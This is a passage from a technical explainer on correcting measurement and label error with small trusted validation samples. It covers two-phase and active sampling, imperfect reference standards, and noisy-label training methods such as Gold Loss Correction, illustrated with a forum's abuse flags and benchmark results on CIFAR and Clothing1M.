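The remedy still assumes that the instrument's errors follow the same pattern in the validation study and the main study. Nobody can test this directly, because the main study has no trusted measurements. Ackerman, Siddique and Stuart (2019), in *Transportability of Outcome Measurement Error Correction*, give a simple formula for the bias that results when the assumption is false. Suppose that people understate their salt intake by an extra 10 milligrams for each year of age, and that participants in the validation study are on average eight years older than those in the main study. The correction is then off by 10 × 8 = 80 milligrams. If either number were zero there would be no bias, so a difference between the two groups causes bias only if it involves something that affects the errors. Ackerman and colleagues suggest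 giving more weight to the validation participants who most resemble the people in the main study. Weighting can't adjust for unrecorded characteristics, or for a main study that includes people over fifty when the validation study has none.

### Measuring everyone cheaply, then choosing whom to check

The statistician Jerzy Neyman described two-phase sampling in 1938. Researchers measure everyone cheaply in the first phase, then use the results to choose a small group to measure properly in the second. The forum has already completed the first phase, so it can divide its comments into two strata, flagged and passed, and draw a random sample from each. It then averages the trusted labels within each stratum and combines the two averages, weighting each by its stratum's true size. This weighting lets the forum check one stratum much more heavily than the other without biasing the estimate.

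How heavily it should check each one follows from a rule that Neyman had published in 1934. With $m$ checks in total, stratum $h$ should receive

$$m_h=m\,\frac{N_h\,\sigma_h}{\sum_k N_k\,\sigma_k},$$

where $N_h$ is the size of the stratum and $\sigma_h$ is its residual standard deviation, meaning the spread of whatever the cheap data cannot predict. A stratum in which every comment had the same true label would need only one check, however large it was. For the forum, with 500 checks, the rule gives:

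| | Share of comments | Share abusive | Standard deviation | Share × standard deviation | Checks in proportion to size | Checks under Neyman's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 17% | 47% | 0.50 | 0.085 | 85 | 200 |
| Passed | 83% | 2.4% | 0.15 | 0.127 | 415 | 300 |

For a typical error of one percentage point, a simple random sample needs 900 checks, stratified sampling in proportion to size needs about 620, and Neyman's allocation needs 450. The tuned prediction-powered estimate also needs about 620, because it uses the same information from the flags as proportional stratified sampling does, only after the checking instead of before. Neyman's allocation needs fewer checks because it also moves them to where the flags leave the most doubt.

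It also keeps its advantage when abuse is rare. With the same symbols as before ($\theta$ for the true rate, $q_1$ for sensitivity and $q_0$ for specificity), the variance under Neyman's allocation is

$$\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{m}\left(\sqrt{q_1(1-q_0)}+\sqrt{(1-q_1)\,q_0}\right)^2 .$$

The fraction in front is the variance of a simple random sample. The squared bracket does not depend on $\theta$, and for these reviewers it is exactly one half. At a 1% rate of abuse, using the cheap labels to adjust the estimate saved about 130 of some 2,500 checks, whereas using them to decide what to check saves about 1,240. However, the 740 or so checks among passed comments would find only one or two abusive ones, so the forum could not be very confident about how precise its estimate was.

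Neyman's rule also requires standard deviations that nobody knows before checking. If the unchecked data follow the true values closely, researchers can use them to estimate the standard deviations well, as *Optimal two-phase sampling designs for generalized raking estimators* (2025) explains. Otherwise, they can check in waves and use each wave to plan the next. Lumley and Chen (2022), in *Choosing good subsamples for regression modelling*, describe a study of 10,335 children's health records in which auditors checked 996 records in six waves, with about half of the checks in the first two. A first wave that is too small gives poor estimates of the standard deviations, but a very large one may take more cases from some strata than the best plan would.

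### When choosing cases does harm

Deliberately choosing which cases to check is less attractive when the analysis depends on an assumed relation between the two measurements. *Sampling Strategies for Internal Validation Samples for Exposure Measurement–Error Correction* (Nab, van Smeden and colleagues, 2021) simulated studies of how fat around the organs affects insulin resistance. The trusted measurement was an MRI scan and the cheap one was waist circumference. Each study had 650 people, of whom 260 had a scan. The researchers chose these 260 at random, in roughly equal numbers from ten slices of the range of waist sizes, or from the two extremes (the 130 smallest and 130 largest waists). They hoped that a wider spread of waist sizes would give a more precise estimate of the calibration line, which relates the two measurements.

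With regression calibration, the mean squared error was on average 10% lower for stratified sampling than for random sampling, and 12% lower for sampling the extremes. When only a tenth of the people had scans, the reductions were 31% and 36%. But both methods also made the estimates more biased. With 260 scans, their estimates were up to nearly 10% too low, and the coverage of their 95% intervals fell to about 90% in the worst cases, while random sampling kept the bias within about 1%. With 65 scans, their estimates were up to 24.5% too low, and coverage fell as far as 63%. Random sampling also did worse with 65 scans, but its bias was at most 10% and its coverage at least 83%. Nab and colleagues therefore recommend random sampling in general.

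The bias was greatest when the distribution of fat was very skewed. In that case, the relation between waist and fat is probably curved, so a straight line fitted mainly to the extremes predicts poorly in the middle, where most people are.

These simulations all assumed nondifferential error, meaning that waist size gives no further information about insulin resistance once the amount of fat around the organs is known. Real data from the Netherlands seem to break this assumption, since waist size also reflects fat under the skin, which is itself linked to insulin resistance. With scans for everyone, insulin resistance was 27% higher per standard deviation of fat around the organs. Waist circumference alone gave 30%, and standard regression calibration with a random validation sample gave 67%, so the correction was much worse than no correction. Analyzing only a random sample of scans, without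 the waist measurements, gave 26%. When Nab and colleagues simulated differential error, this scans-only analysis had no bias if people were chosen randomly, but a 10% bias with stratified sampling and 30% with sampling from the extremes.

These results are compatible with the case for Neyman's allocation, because the regressions gave each scanned person the same weight, whatever their chance of selection, whereas the forum weights its strata back to their true sizes. Weighting can't correct a sample of extremes, though, because people with middling waists had no chance of selection. Similarly, a forum that checks only flagged comments will learn a lot about false alarms but nothing about the abuse its reviewers miss.

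### Checking where the predictor is unsure

Active statistical inference takes the idea of strata further and gives every case its own chance of being checked. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, use the estimate

$$\hat\theta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[f_i+\frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i-f_i)\right],$$

where $f_i$ is the model's prediction for case $i$, $\pi_i$ is the chance of checking it, and $\xi_i$ is 1 if the check takes place and 0 otherwise. A case with a 1 in 20 chance counts for itself and for 19 others like it that nobody checked. The estimate is unbiased however bad the predictions are, provided that every $\pi_i$ is known and above zero. With equal chances, it becomes the untuned prediction-powered estimate.

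Ideally, the chance of checking a case is proportional to the expected size of the model's error on it. Zrnic and Candès approximate the expected error with the model's uncertainty. For example, if a model gives a comment a probability $p$ of being abusive, the chance of checking it is proportional to $p$ or $1-p$, whichever is smaller. In their most favorable experiment, this method needed over 80% fewer labels than a random sample without predictions.

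The method is weakest when the model is confident but wrong. Suppose a comment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being checked because the model labeled it with high confidence. If the label is wrong, the forum will probably never find out, and if it does, that one error will count a thousand times. The estimate is still right on average, but any single estimate may be far off. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) reports very noisy estimates when the uncertainty scores are poor. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, call the original method brittle for the same reason and replace it with a smoother rule learned from data. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) uses a simpler protection and spreads part of the budget evenly across all cases. If half the budget goes to uniform sampling, no case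 can count for more than twice what it would in a simple random sample.

The original method tosses a separate weighted coin for each case, so the total number of checks varies, which also adds noise. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (Skalnes and Oberst, 2026) fixes that number in advance while still making some cases more likely to be checked than others. In 14 comparisons with the coin-toss method, its error was never significantly larger, and in six it was 3% to 30% smaller. It also beat simple random sampling by 9% to 42% in eight of ten tests on real datasets.

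In one of the other two tests, Skalnes and Oberst took a model that predicts whether survey respondents approve of Trump and deliberately shifted all its probabilities upward. A 50% chance of approving became 95%, and a 5% chance became about 50%. As a result, respondents whose answers were actually hard to predict were about a tenth as likely to be checked as those whose answers were easy to predict. The typical error was 86% larger than with simple random sampling, equivalent to losing about seven in ten checks.

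For evaluating language models, more elaborate methods often improve little on simple stratified sampling. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) proposed stratifying because an automatic rater may be reliable on the capital of France and unreliable on the best way to cook a hamburger. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested more elaborate methods against a baseline that sorts answers into ten bins by automatic score, checks each bin in proportion to its size, and averages the human labels. Correcting the baseline estimate with the automatic scores reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%. Across 19 question-answering systems, a robust form of active inference beat the same procedure with uniform sampling 18 times, but it beat the baseline only four times. Unequal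 allocation helped more in some datasets but made estimates worse in others, where people disagreed about answers that the automatic judge had scored confidently. A developer without good evidence about where a judge fails should probably start with the baseline.

### Errors too rare to find

A developer may care less about an average than about whether a rare, serious failure happens at all. If failures occur at rate $p$, the probability that $n$ random checks find none is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

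$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac3n .$$

If random checks find no failures, 300 of them are enough to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, and 3,000 are enough to show that it is below 0.1%. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 cases, 10,000 random checks will miss it with probability $0.9999^{10{,}000}$, or about 37%. Having a 95% chance of seeing at least one requires 30,000 checks. A system that answers ten million questions a day would produce a thousand failures this rare every day.

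A quick screen can make failures much easier to find. Suppose it selects 1% of cases, and these include 80% of the failures. If the failure rate among the selected cases is 0.8%, checking about 375 of them gives a 95% chance of finding a failure. Ruling out failures in the remaining 99% still takes many checks. If about one in 50,000 of those cases is a failure, 10,000 checks that find none show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 3 in 10,000, which is about fifteen times the actual rate. If developers built the screen from failures they already knew about, it is likely to miss unfamiliar kinds.

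The rule also assumes that checkers make no mistakes. If they miss half of all failures, the upper bound doubles to $6/n$. If they raise a false alarm once in 1,000 cases, 10,000 checks will produce about ten false alarms for each real failure.

### When the checkers make mistakes

Medical researchers call a perfect reference measurement a gold standard and an imperfect one an "alloyed gold standard", a term that Sholom Wacholder and colleagues used in a 1993 paper on validation studies. *Measurement Error Correction for Logistic Regression Models with an "Alloyed Gold Standard"* (Spiegelman, Schneeweiss and McDermott, 1997) proved that regression calibration is unbiased with an imperfect reference if the reference's errors are uncorrelated with those of the measurement being corrected.

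The salt questionnaire shows why. Let $T$ be a person's true intake, $Z=T+u$ the questionnaire's figure, and $X=T+e$ the figure from a food diary that serves as the reference. If neither error depends on true intake, the slope of the line that predicts $X$ from $Z$ is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,Z)}{\mathrm{Var}(Z)}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)+\mathrm{Cov}(e,u)}{\mathrm{Var}(Z)} .$$

The diary's error $e$ biases the slope only through its covariance with the questionnaire's error $u$. If the two errors are independent, the slope is ½, as it would be with a perfect reference, and dividing the distorted effect of ½ by this slope gives the true effect of 1. The diary's errors still make the result less precise, but adding participants can fix that.

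But someone who forgets to mention snacks on the questionnaire may leave them out of the diary too. If the covariance of the two errors is half the variance of true intake, the slope becomes ¾ and the corrected effect is ⅔ of the true effect. The correction then recovers only a third of the effect lost to measurement error. A larger validation study would estimate the same wrong slope more precisely.

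Repeating the diary helps with errors that are fresh each time, because a model can separate independent errors from true intake. It doesn't help with snacks that a person always forgets. Spiegelman and colleagues' solution is to add a third kind of measurement, perhaps a blood test, whose errors are unrelated to those of the other two. If it records true intake plus independent error, its covariance with the diary is the variance of true intake, $\mathrm{Var}(T)$. Any covariance between the diary and the questionnaire beyond that must come from shared error. In their data on exercise, vitamins and fat, the error correlations tended to be small, and treating the reference as perfect made little difference. Shared error is worth testing for, but it isn't always serious.

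With yes-or-no labels, even independent mistakes cause bias. Suppose the forum's checkers miss 10% of abusive comments and label 2% of harmless ones abusive, independently of the reviewers. They will estimate the rate of abuse at 10.8% when it is really 10%, and the reviewers' sensitivity will look like 68% when it is really 80%. In simulations of medical tests, *Estimating diagnostic test accuracy using a "fuzzy gold standard"* (Phelps and Hutson, 1995) likewise found that independent errors in the reference make a test look worse than it is, while errors shared with the test can make it look better.

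Repeated checks can correct for independent errors. If three checkers judge the same comments, there are eight possible patterns of answers, whose shares must add up to 100%, so the data supply seven independent numbers. The rate of abuse and each checker's sensitivity and specificity make seven unknowns, and the forum can usually solve for all of them without knowing the truth about any comment. This requires the checkers' mistakes to be independent of one another. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) reviews such methods, which work only under certain conditions.

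Suppose instead that the checkers are right about everything except sarcasm. Of every 1,000 comments, reviewers wrongly flag 90, including 50 sarcastic ones that the checkers also mistake for abuse. The checkers label 15% of comments as abuse, so the correction removes only two of the seven points of bias. The reviewers now appear to have a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 95%, both better than the true figures. Adding checkers who misread sarcasm in the same way produces more agreement, which a statistical model would treat as evidence of accuracy.

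A reference's independence is therefore separate from its accuracy. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of software for detecting infections at the roots of teeth, discusses studies that compare the software's reading of an X-ray with an expert's reading of the same X-ray. The software and the expert will both miss an infection that doesn't show up on the image. A three-dimensional scan is independent of the X-ray, but it also misses about a tenth of the infections that tissue samples reveal.

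The same problem arises with language models when one model checks another that learned from mostly the same text, or when a person judges an answer only by how convincing it sounds. Running the code or looking up the record may cost far more per case but still be the better choice, because a few dozen unbiased labels can be more useful than any number of heavily biased ones.

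## Can a few correct labels rescue a classifier trained on mostly wrong ones?

A few correct labels can be enough to train a good classifier from mostly wrong ones, as long as the mistakes follow a pattern simple enough to learn from those few. The methods that do this use the trusted labels to estimate how the untrusted labels go wrong, then train again on the untrusted data with a corrected loss. (Training works by reducing the loss, which measures how badly the predictions fit the labels.) Because these methods retrain and rarely repair the old classifier, they need the untrusted data and its labels.

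### Three kinds of label noise

Researchers call wrong labels "label noise" even when the errors are systematic. Under uniform noise, every label has the same chance of being wrong, and a wrong label is equally likely to name any of the other classes. Under class-dependent noise, the chance of each mistake depends on the true class. The forum's reviewers, for example, miss 20% of abusive comments but wrongly flag 10% of harmless ones. A noise transition matrix describes both kinds completely, with one row for each true class and one column for each possible label.

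Under input-dependent noise, the chance of a mistake also depends on the example, as when reviewers mistake sarcasm for abuse. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) creates such noise deliberately by degrading images before a group of classifiers labels them. Lowering the contrast of a dog photo hides the fur and snout, so the dog starts to look like a black cat. Adding specks to a handwritten 5 fills its gaps until it resembles an 8.

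### When wrong labels do no harm

With two classes and uniform noise, it matters a great deal whether more or less than half of the labels are wrong. Suppose each label flips with probability $\eta$, and a classifier has a true error rate of $e$. It disagrees with the recorded label if it is wrong and the label is right, or if it is right and the label is wrong. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives the resulting rate of disagreement:

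$$(1-\eta)\,e+\eta\,(1-e)=\eta+(1-2\eta)\,e .$$

| Classifier | True error | Disagreement with labels, 30% flipped | Disagreement with labels, 70% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 30% | 70% |
| Fairly good | 10% | 34% | 66% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always wrong | 100% | 70% | 30% |

Training selects the classifier that disagrees with the fewest labels. If 30% of binary labels are flipped, that is still the perfect classifier, so no correction is needed, but if 70% are flipped, it is the classifier that is always wrong.

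Flipping 30% of the labels shrinks the gap between a perfect classifier and a fairly good one from 10 points to 4, and smaller gaps take more data to detect. In the guarantee that Diochnos presents, the number of examples needed grows as $1/(1-2\eta)^2$, where $\eta$ is the fraction of labels flipped. Compared with no flips, this requires about 6 times as many examples at 30% flips and 100 times as many at 45%.

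The formula gives the same factor of 6 when 70% of the labels are flipped. Labels that are wrong 70% of the time hold as much information as labels that are wrong 30% of the time, but using that information requires knowing that most of the labels are reversed. This can't be determined from the labels alone, because flipping 30% of the labels from one rule gives the same data as flipping 70% of the labels from the opposite rule. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) points out more generally that noise rates cannot be identified from noisy labels without further assumptions. A common assumption rules out the reversal. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026), for instance, assumes that each label is more likely to appear on examples of its own class than on examples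 of any other class.

A few trusted labels can instead show whether the training labels were reversed. Suppose the forum has trained a classifier that is either 95% right or, if the labels were reversed, 95% wrong. The forum tests it on five trusted comments and reverses its answers if most of them are wrong. This test leads to the wrong choice about once in a thousand times.

With more classes, a classifier can tolerate much more uniform noise. If 80% of the labels in a ten-class problem are wrong, the correct label still appears on 20% of each class's examples, while each wrong label appears on only about 9%. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, trained a small network on images of handwritten digits and found that its accuracy held up until about 90% of the labels were wrong, then collapsed. A classifier trained on mostly wrong labels may therefore not need a trusted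 set if the errors are spread evenly across the wrong classes.

Class-dependent noise is a bigger problem. Suppose other reviewers never flag a harmless comment but miss 60% of the abusive ones. Even a clearly abusive comment then has only a 40% chance of being flagged, so a classifier that always predicts the likelier label will flag nothing. The labels are still informative, since only abusive comments get flagged. The forum can fix the classifier by lowering its flagging threshold from 50% to 20%, but it needs to know the noise transition matrix to choose that threshold.

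### Gold Loss Correction

*Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2018) introduced Gold Loss Correction, an influential way of estimating the matrix from a small trusted set. The trusted examples have only correct labels, so there are no pairs of right and wrong labels to count. The method instead uses a classifier to predict the untrusted label each example would have received.

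It starts by training this classifier on the untrusted data, errors included. For the forum, the classifier's output is the probability that a reviewer would flag a given comment. The next step is to run it on the trusted examples and average its predictions within each true class:

$$\hat C_{ij}=\frac{1}{|A_i|}\sum_{x\in A_i}\hat p(\tilde y=j\mid x),$$

where $A_i$ is the set of trusted examples of class $i$ and $\tilde y$ is the untrusted label. Say the forum has four trusted comments of each kind. The classifier gives the abusive ones a 90%, 85%, 75% and 70% chance of a flag, which average 80%. It gives the harmless ones 5%, 5%, 10% and 20%, which average 10%. The estimated matrix is

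$$\hat C=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix},$$

with abusive comments in the top row and flags in the left column.

The last step is to train a new classifier that outputs the probability $p$ that a comment is really abusive. The training procedure multiplies this output by the matrix to get the chance of a flag, $0.8p+0.1(1-p)=0.1+0.7p$, and compares that with the reviewer's label. If reviewers flag 73% of comments of some kind, the best fit is $p=0.9$. This is the same algebra as the Rogan-Gladen formula, applied separately to each kind of comment instead of once to the whole forum. For trusted examples, the training procedure compares $p$ directly with the true label.

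The correction also makes training more tolerant of labels that are probably wrong. If $p$ is 0.9 and the reviewer passed the comment, the ordinary loss is $-\ln 0.1$, or 2.3, while the corrected loss is $-\ln 0.27$, or 1.3. If labels in both classes were flipped 70% of the time, the matrix would have 0.3 on the diagonal and 0.7 elsewhere, so the chance of a flag would be $0.7-0.4p$. Comments flagged 30% of the time would then get $p=1$, and the reversal would need no special treatment.

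The averaging step assumes that, once the input is known, the true label gives no further information about the untrusted one. If half of the comments reading "nice work" are sincere and half are abusive, and reviewers who read the whole thread label every one correctly, a classifier given only the comment will predict a 50% chance of a flag each time. The method will then estimate that reviewers miss half of the abuse, when they miss none. Hendrycks and colleagues prove that this problem disappears if every input has one definite true class. Clear photographs nearly meet that condition, which probably explains why the method worked on them.

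### How well it worked

Many of the tests used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each have 50,000 small training photographs, divided into 10 and 100 classes respectively. Hendrycks and colleagues kept the correct labels for a trusted fraction and corrupted the rest. A trusted fraction of 5% gives 2,500 trusted labels, or about 250 per class in CIFAR-10 and 25 in CIFAR-100. A "flip" changes the corrupted labels in each class to a single other class, while hierarchical noise spreads them over similar classes, such as bed and couch.

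| Dataset and noise, 5% trusted | Error with trusted labels only | Error with no correction | Error with Gold Loss Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 39.6% | 31.9% | 9.0% |
| CIFAR-10, flips | 39.6% | 53.3% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-100, uniform | 82.4% | 48.8% | 42.4% |
| CIFAR-100, flips | 82.4% | 62.1% | 27.1% |
| CIFAR-100, hierarchical | 82.4% | 50.9% | 34.8% |

Each of these figures is the area under a curve of test error against corruption strength, measured from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which is roughly the average error over that range. The method did better on flips than on uniform noise because the range includes full-strength corruption. At full strength, uniform noise replaces every label with a random one and leaves nothing to recover. Flips at full strength make every label wrong, but if no two classes flip to the same one, a matrix can translate all the labels back.

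The 2,500 trusted photographs were far too few to train a good classifier on their own, but they made it possible to learn from the other 47,500.

A rival method that estimates the matrix from untrusted labels alone had an error of 9.1% on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise, almost the same as Gold Loss Correction. With flips, its error was 38.6%. The trusted labels therefore helped very little when errors were spread across all classes, but a great deal when each class was mislabeled as one other class. When more than half of a class's labels are flipped, the wrong label becomes the most common one for that class, and the untrusted data contain no sign that it is wrong.

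The benefit of adding more trusted labels depended on the data and the type of noise. On CIFAR-100 with flips, trusting 5% of the examples was nearly enough, and even replacing the estimated matrix with the true one lowered the error by less than a percentage point. With uniform noise on the same photographs, raising the trusted share from 5% to 25% cut the error from 42.4% to 27.3%. On house-number photographs with flips, trusting 0.1% of the examples cut the error from 51.0% to 19.4%, and trusting 5% cut it to 2.2%.

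Hendrycks and colleagues found smaller gains when they did not generate the label noise from a matrix. In one test, the untrusted labels came from a poorly trained classifier that was right about 40% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 7% of the time on CIFAR-100. With 5% of the data trusted, the correction reduced the error from 27.1% to 21.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 71.1% to 68.7% on CIFAR-100.

### Why one matrix is not enough

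Gold Loss Correction is now mainly of historical interest, partly because a single matrix can't describe noise that depends on the input. Suppose all of the reviewers' false alarms come from sarcasm. Of every 1,000 comments, 900 are harmless, and 90 of those are sarcastic. Reviewers flag all 90 and none of the other 810. Their flag rate for harmless comments is still 10%, so the matrix doesn't change. But they flag 100% of sarcastic comments, and the highest rate the matrix allows is the 80% for abuse. The best fit for sarcasm is therefore $p=1$, so the corrected classifier treats every sarcastic comment as abusive, no matter how precisely the 10% is estimated.

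*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) reports a substantial drop in performance for matrix methods when the noise depends on the image instead of being uniform. Other methods can have the same problem. Islam and colleagues found that some popular methods coped with errors from unreliable labelers but failed at a similar error rate when the labels were made from degraded images. We therefore can't conclude much from a method's success at "40% noise" without also knowing where the errors fall.

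The correction can fail with a large network even when the matrix is right. With the forum's matrix, the chance of a flag is $0.1+0.7p$, so the loss is lowest at $p=1$ for any flagged comment and at $p=0$ for any passed one. A network with enough capacity to treat every comment separately will therefore end up reproducing the reviewers' labels. The correction works only while the network has to give similar answers to similar comments, which forces it to account for the mixture of flags and passes among them.

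In *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction*, Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving the network the true matrix. Accuracy on both CIFAR sets rose at first, then fell with long training to the level of a network with no correction. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a fairly small network for 75 passes over the data, and probably stopped before accuracy fell.

Feng and colleagues prevented the decline by limiting what the network learns from the labels. They took a network pretrained on images without labels, froze it, and trained only a linear classifier on its internal features, blending pairs of images to discourage memorizing. On CIFAR-10 with 90% uniform noise, accuracy was 82.5%, against 42.9% for standard loss correction. The frozen features did not help on Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photographs from shopping sites, where accuracy was 61.9%, against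 69.8% for loss correction. Training the pretrained network along with the classifier raised accuracy there to 72.2%.

The matrix is still used, but now usually as one component of a larger method. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026), for example, uses one to train a model, then blends the model's predictions with the recorded labels.

### Weighting examples by their effect on trusted loss

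*Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (2018) weights each untrusted example according to whether learning from it also improves the model on a small trusted set. This approach does not require describing the noise.

Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss on untrusted example $i$, meaning the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to increase that loss fastest. Let $g_T$ be the same for the average loss on the trusted set. A training step of size $s$ with weights $w_i$ moves the parameters by $-s\sum_i w_i g_i$, so the trusted loss changes by approximately

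$$-s\sum_i w_i\,(g_i\cdot g_T).$$

The method raises an example's weight when its gradient points the same way as $g_T$, because training on it lowers the trusted loss. If the gradient points the opposite way, training on the example would raise that loss, so the method reduces its weight, to zero if necessary. For example, if the forum's trusted set includes a few sarcastic comments labeled "harmless", training on a reviewer's flag on a similar comment would raise the trusted loss, so that flag loses weight. The method can therefore handle input-dependent errors if the trusted set contains similar cases.

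But a weight of zero discards an example that a matrix could still use. Hendrycks and colleagues compared the two methods on flipped labels, with 5% of the data trusted. On CIFAR-10, reweighting had an error of 21.9%, and their matrix method had 6.6%. On CIFAR-100, reweighting had an error of 67.2%, worse than no correction. This noise was ideal for a matrix, so the comparison probably overstates their method's advantage.

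*Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhang, Holtz et al., 2025) shows that reweighting also stops working at a predictable point. The paper proves that training goes through three phases for very wide networks and data in which examples of the same class resemble each other. First, correctly labeled examples gain weight and mislabeled ones lose it. Next, the mislabeled examples stay at zero weight while the model learns to fit the trusted set. Once it fits that set, $g_T$ is close to zero and small approximation errors begin to determine the weights, so mislabeled examples can regain weight and the model may start to memorize them. The two-weight model at the beginning stopped improving for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues suggest replacing the gradients with a comparison of internal features, which takes less computation and gave more stable results in their tests.

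### Correcting the labels one by one

Recent methods that have a small clean set often try to repair each label instead of discarding it. *TrustNet* (Ghiassi, Younesian and colleagues, 2020) moved toward this by training a network on the 10% of examples that had both a given and a verified label. The network predicts the true label from an image and its given label, so it can treat two images with the same given label differently.

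*Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (Lin, Liu and Zhou, 2026) requires only verified labels for the clean examples. Its classifier has two outputs, one for the true class and one for the label the untrusted source would give. As in Gold Loss Correction, the second output supplies the missing untrusted labels for the clean examples. A small correction network then learns to predict the true class from this simulated label and the classifier's internal features. The network corrects the labels in the untrusted data, and the classifier continues training on the corrected labels. This cycle repeats every five passes.

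A poor correction network could harm the classifier by training it on wrong labels. Lin and colleagues therefore blend each new set of labels with all the earlier ones, including the originals, and choose the proportions that work best on a held-out fifth of the clean examples. On CIFAR-100 with 60% uniform label noise and only 1,000 clean images, the classifier reached 43.5% accuracy with blending and 21.5% without it.

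The table gives final accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 clean images, 45,000 untrusted ones and a noise level of 60%. FasTEN estimates a transition matrix during training, and MW-Net learns weights from the clean set.

| Method | Uniform | Class-dependent | Input-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 59.9% | 70.2% | 39.7% |
| Transition matrix (FasTEN) | 70.0% | 85.7% | 61.9% |
| Reweighting (MW-Net) | 57.0% | 61.7% | 52.4% |
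| Label correction (Lin and colleagues) | 84.6% | 93.0% | 85.2% |

Some of this advantage comes from avoiding memorization late in training, which early stopping can also do. Under uniform noise, the uncorrected network peaked at 82.5% during training, only three points below the best result for label correction. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit by using the clean images only to decide when to stop. Under input-dependent noise, the uncorrected network never got above 68.5%, so correcting the labels made a real difference there.

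Progress on real errors has been less dramatic. About 41% of the labels in Clothing1M are wrong, according to Ghiassi and colleagues. Lin and colleagues reached 80.2% accuracy on this dataset with the full clean set and 78.2% with a tenth of the clean set, compared with 69.2% with no correction. Hendrycks and colleagues had already reached 80.7% in 2018 with Gold Loss Correction, though the comparison is loose because they used a different network and trained it directly on all 50,000 clean images. Still, eight years of better results on artificial noise have not produced an obvious improvement on Clothing1M.

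### The case for ignoring the noise

Zhu and colleagues give a theoretical reason to doubt that elaborate corrections are worth the trouble. Their argument rests on relative signal strength, which measures how much of the evidence for the right class survives in the untrusted labels. Let $\eta_j(x)$ be the true probability that input $x$ belongs to class $j$, and $\tilde\eta_j(x)$ the probability that its untrusted label is $j$. The relative signal strength at $x$ is

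$$\mathcal M(x)=\min_j\frac{\max_i\tilde\eta_i(x)-\tilde\eta_j(x)}{\max_i\eta_i(x)-\eta_j(x)} ,$$

where a ratio of 0/0 counts as infinite. The numerator is the lead of the most common label over label $j$, and the denominator is the lead of the likeliest true class over class $j$. If an image certainly belongs to the second of three classes and the label probabilities are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the smallest lead is 0.6 − 0.3, so the strength is 0.3. If the most common label is wrong, the strength is zero. An earlier measure, the "relative signal exponent" of *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification* (2019), covered only problems in which this never happens.

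With two classes, flipping 30% of labels uniformly gives every input a strength of 0.4, and flipping 70% gives every input a strength of zero. On the forum with the sarcasm problem, the strength is 0.6 for abusive comments, 1 for plain harmless ones and 0 for sarcastic ones.

Now suppose that the strength exceeds some value $\kappa$ on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs. Zhu and colleagues prove that any method using only $n$ untrusted labels will, on some problem of this kind with $K$ classes, have an expected error above the best possible by at least

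$$\frac{K-1}{K}\,\epsilon+\frac{c}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac1n},$$

where $c$ is a constant. Training as if there were no noise has an excess error of at most about

$$\epsilon+\frac{c'}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac Vn},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors, where $c'$ is another constant and $V$ measures how flexible the classifier is. The two bounds have almost the same form, so ignoring the noise is nearly "minimax optimal", meaning that no method can guarantee a much better result in the worst case. For the forum, $\epsilon$ is 9%, the share of sarcastic comments. With unlimited untrusted data, ignoring the noise costs at most 9 points of accuracy, and no other method can guarantee a loss below 4.5. The factor of two arises because a learner who somehow knew which comments had unreliable labels could toss a coin for those.

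The upper bound assumes that training finds the classifier that best fits the untrusted labels, from a family that includes the ideal classifier for those labels but is not too flexible. A large network trained from scratch is too flexible and memorizes the labels. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a linear classifier on features from DINOv2, an image model pretrained without labels, and tested it on versions of CIFAR with real human mistakes. On CIFAR-100 it was 83.2% accurate, against 73.8% for the best competing method. On the worst set of CIFAR-10 labels, 40% of which were wrong, it reached 95.7%, against 96.3% for the best method. DINOv2 probably accounts for most of this accuracy, because it had learned from many more images than the competing methods had. But the result shows that 40% human error can do little harm. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the most common label was wrong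 for at most about 4% of those images.

Trusted labels can still help, because the lower bound applies only to methods that have none. With 70% flips, $\epsilon$ is 100% and no method using only untrusted labels can guarantee better than guessing, yet five trusted labels are enough to reverse the classifier. The bound also assumes the worst possible pattern of errors, though it does not cover data that an opponent has chosen freely, which is a harder problem. Real errors often have a simpler pattern that a few trusted labels can reveal. In the flip experiments on CIFAR-10, ignoring the noise gave an average error of 53.3%, and using 2,500 trusted labels reduced it to 6.6%.

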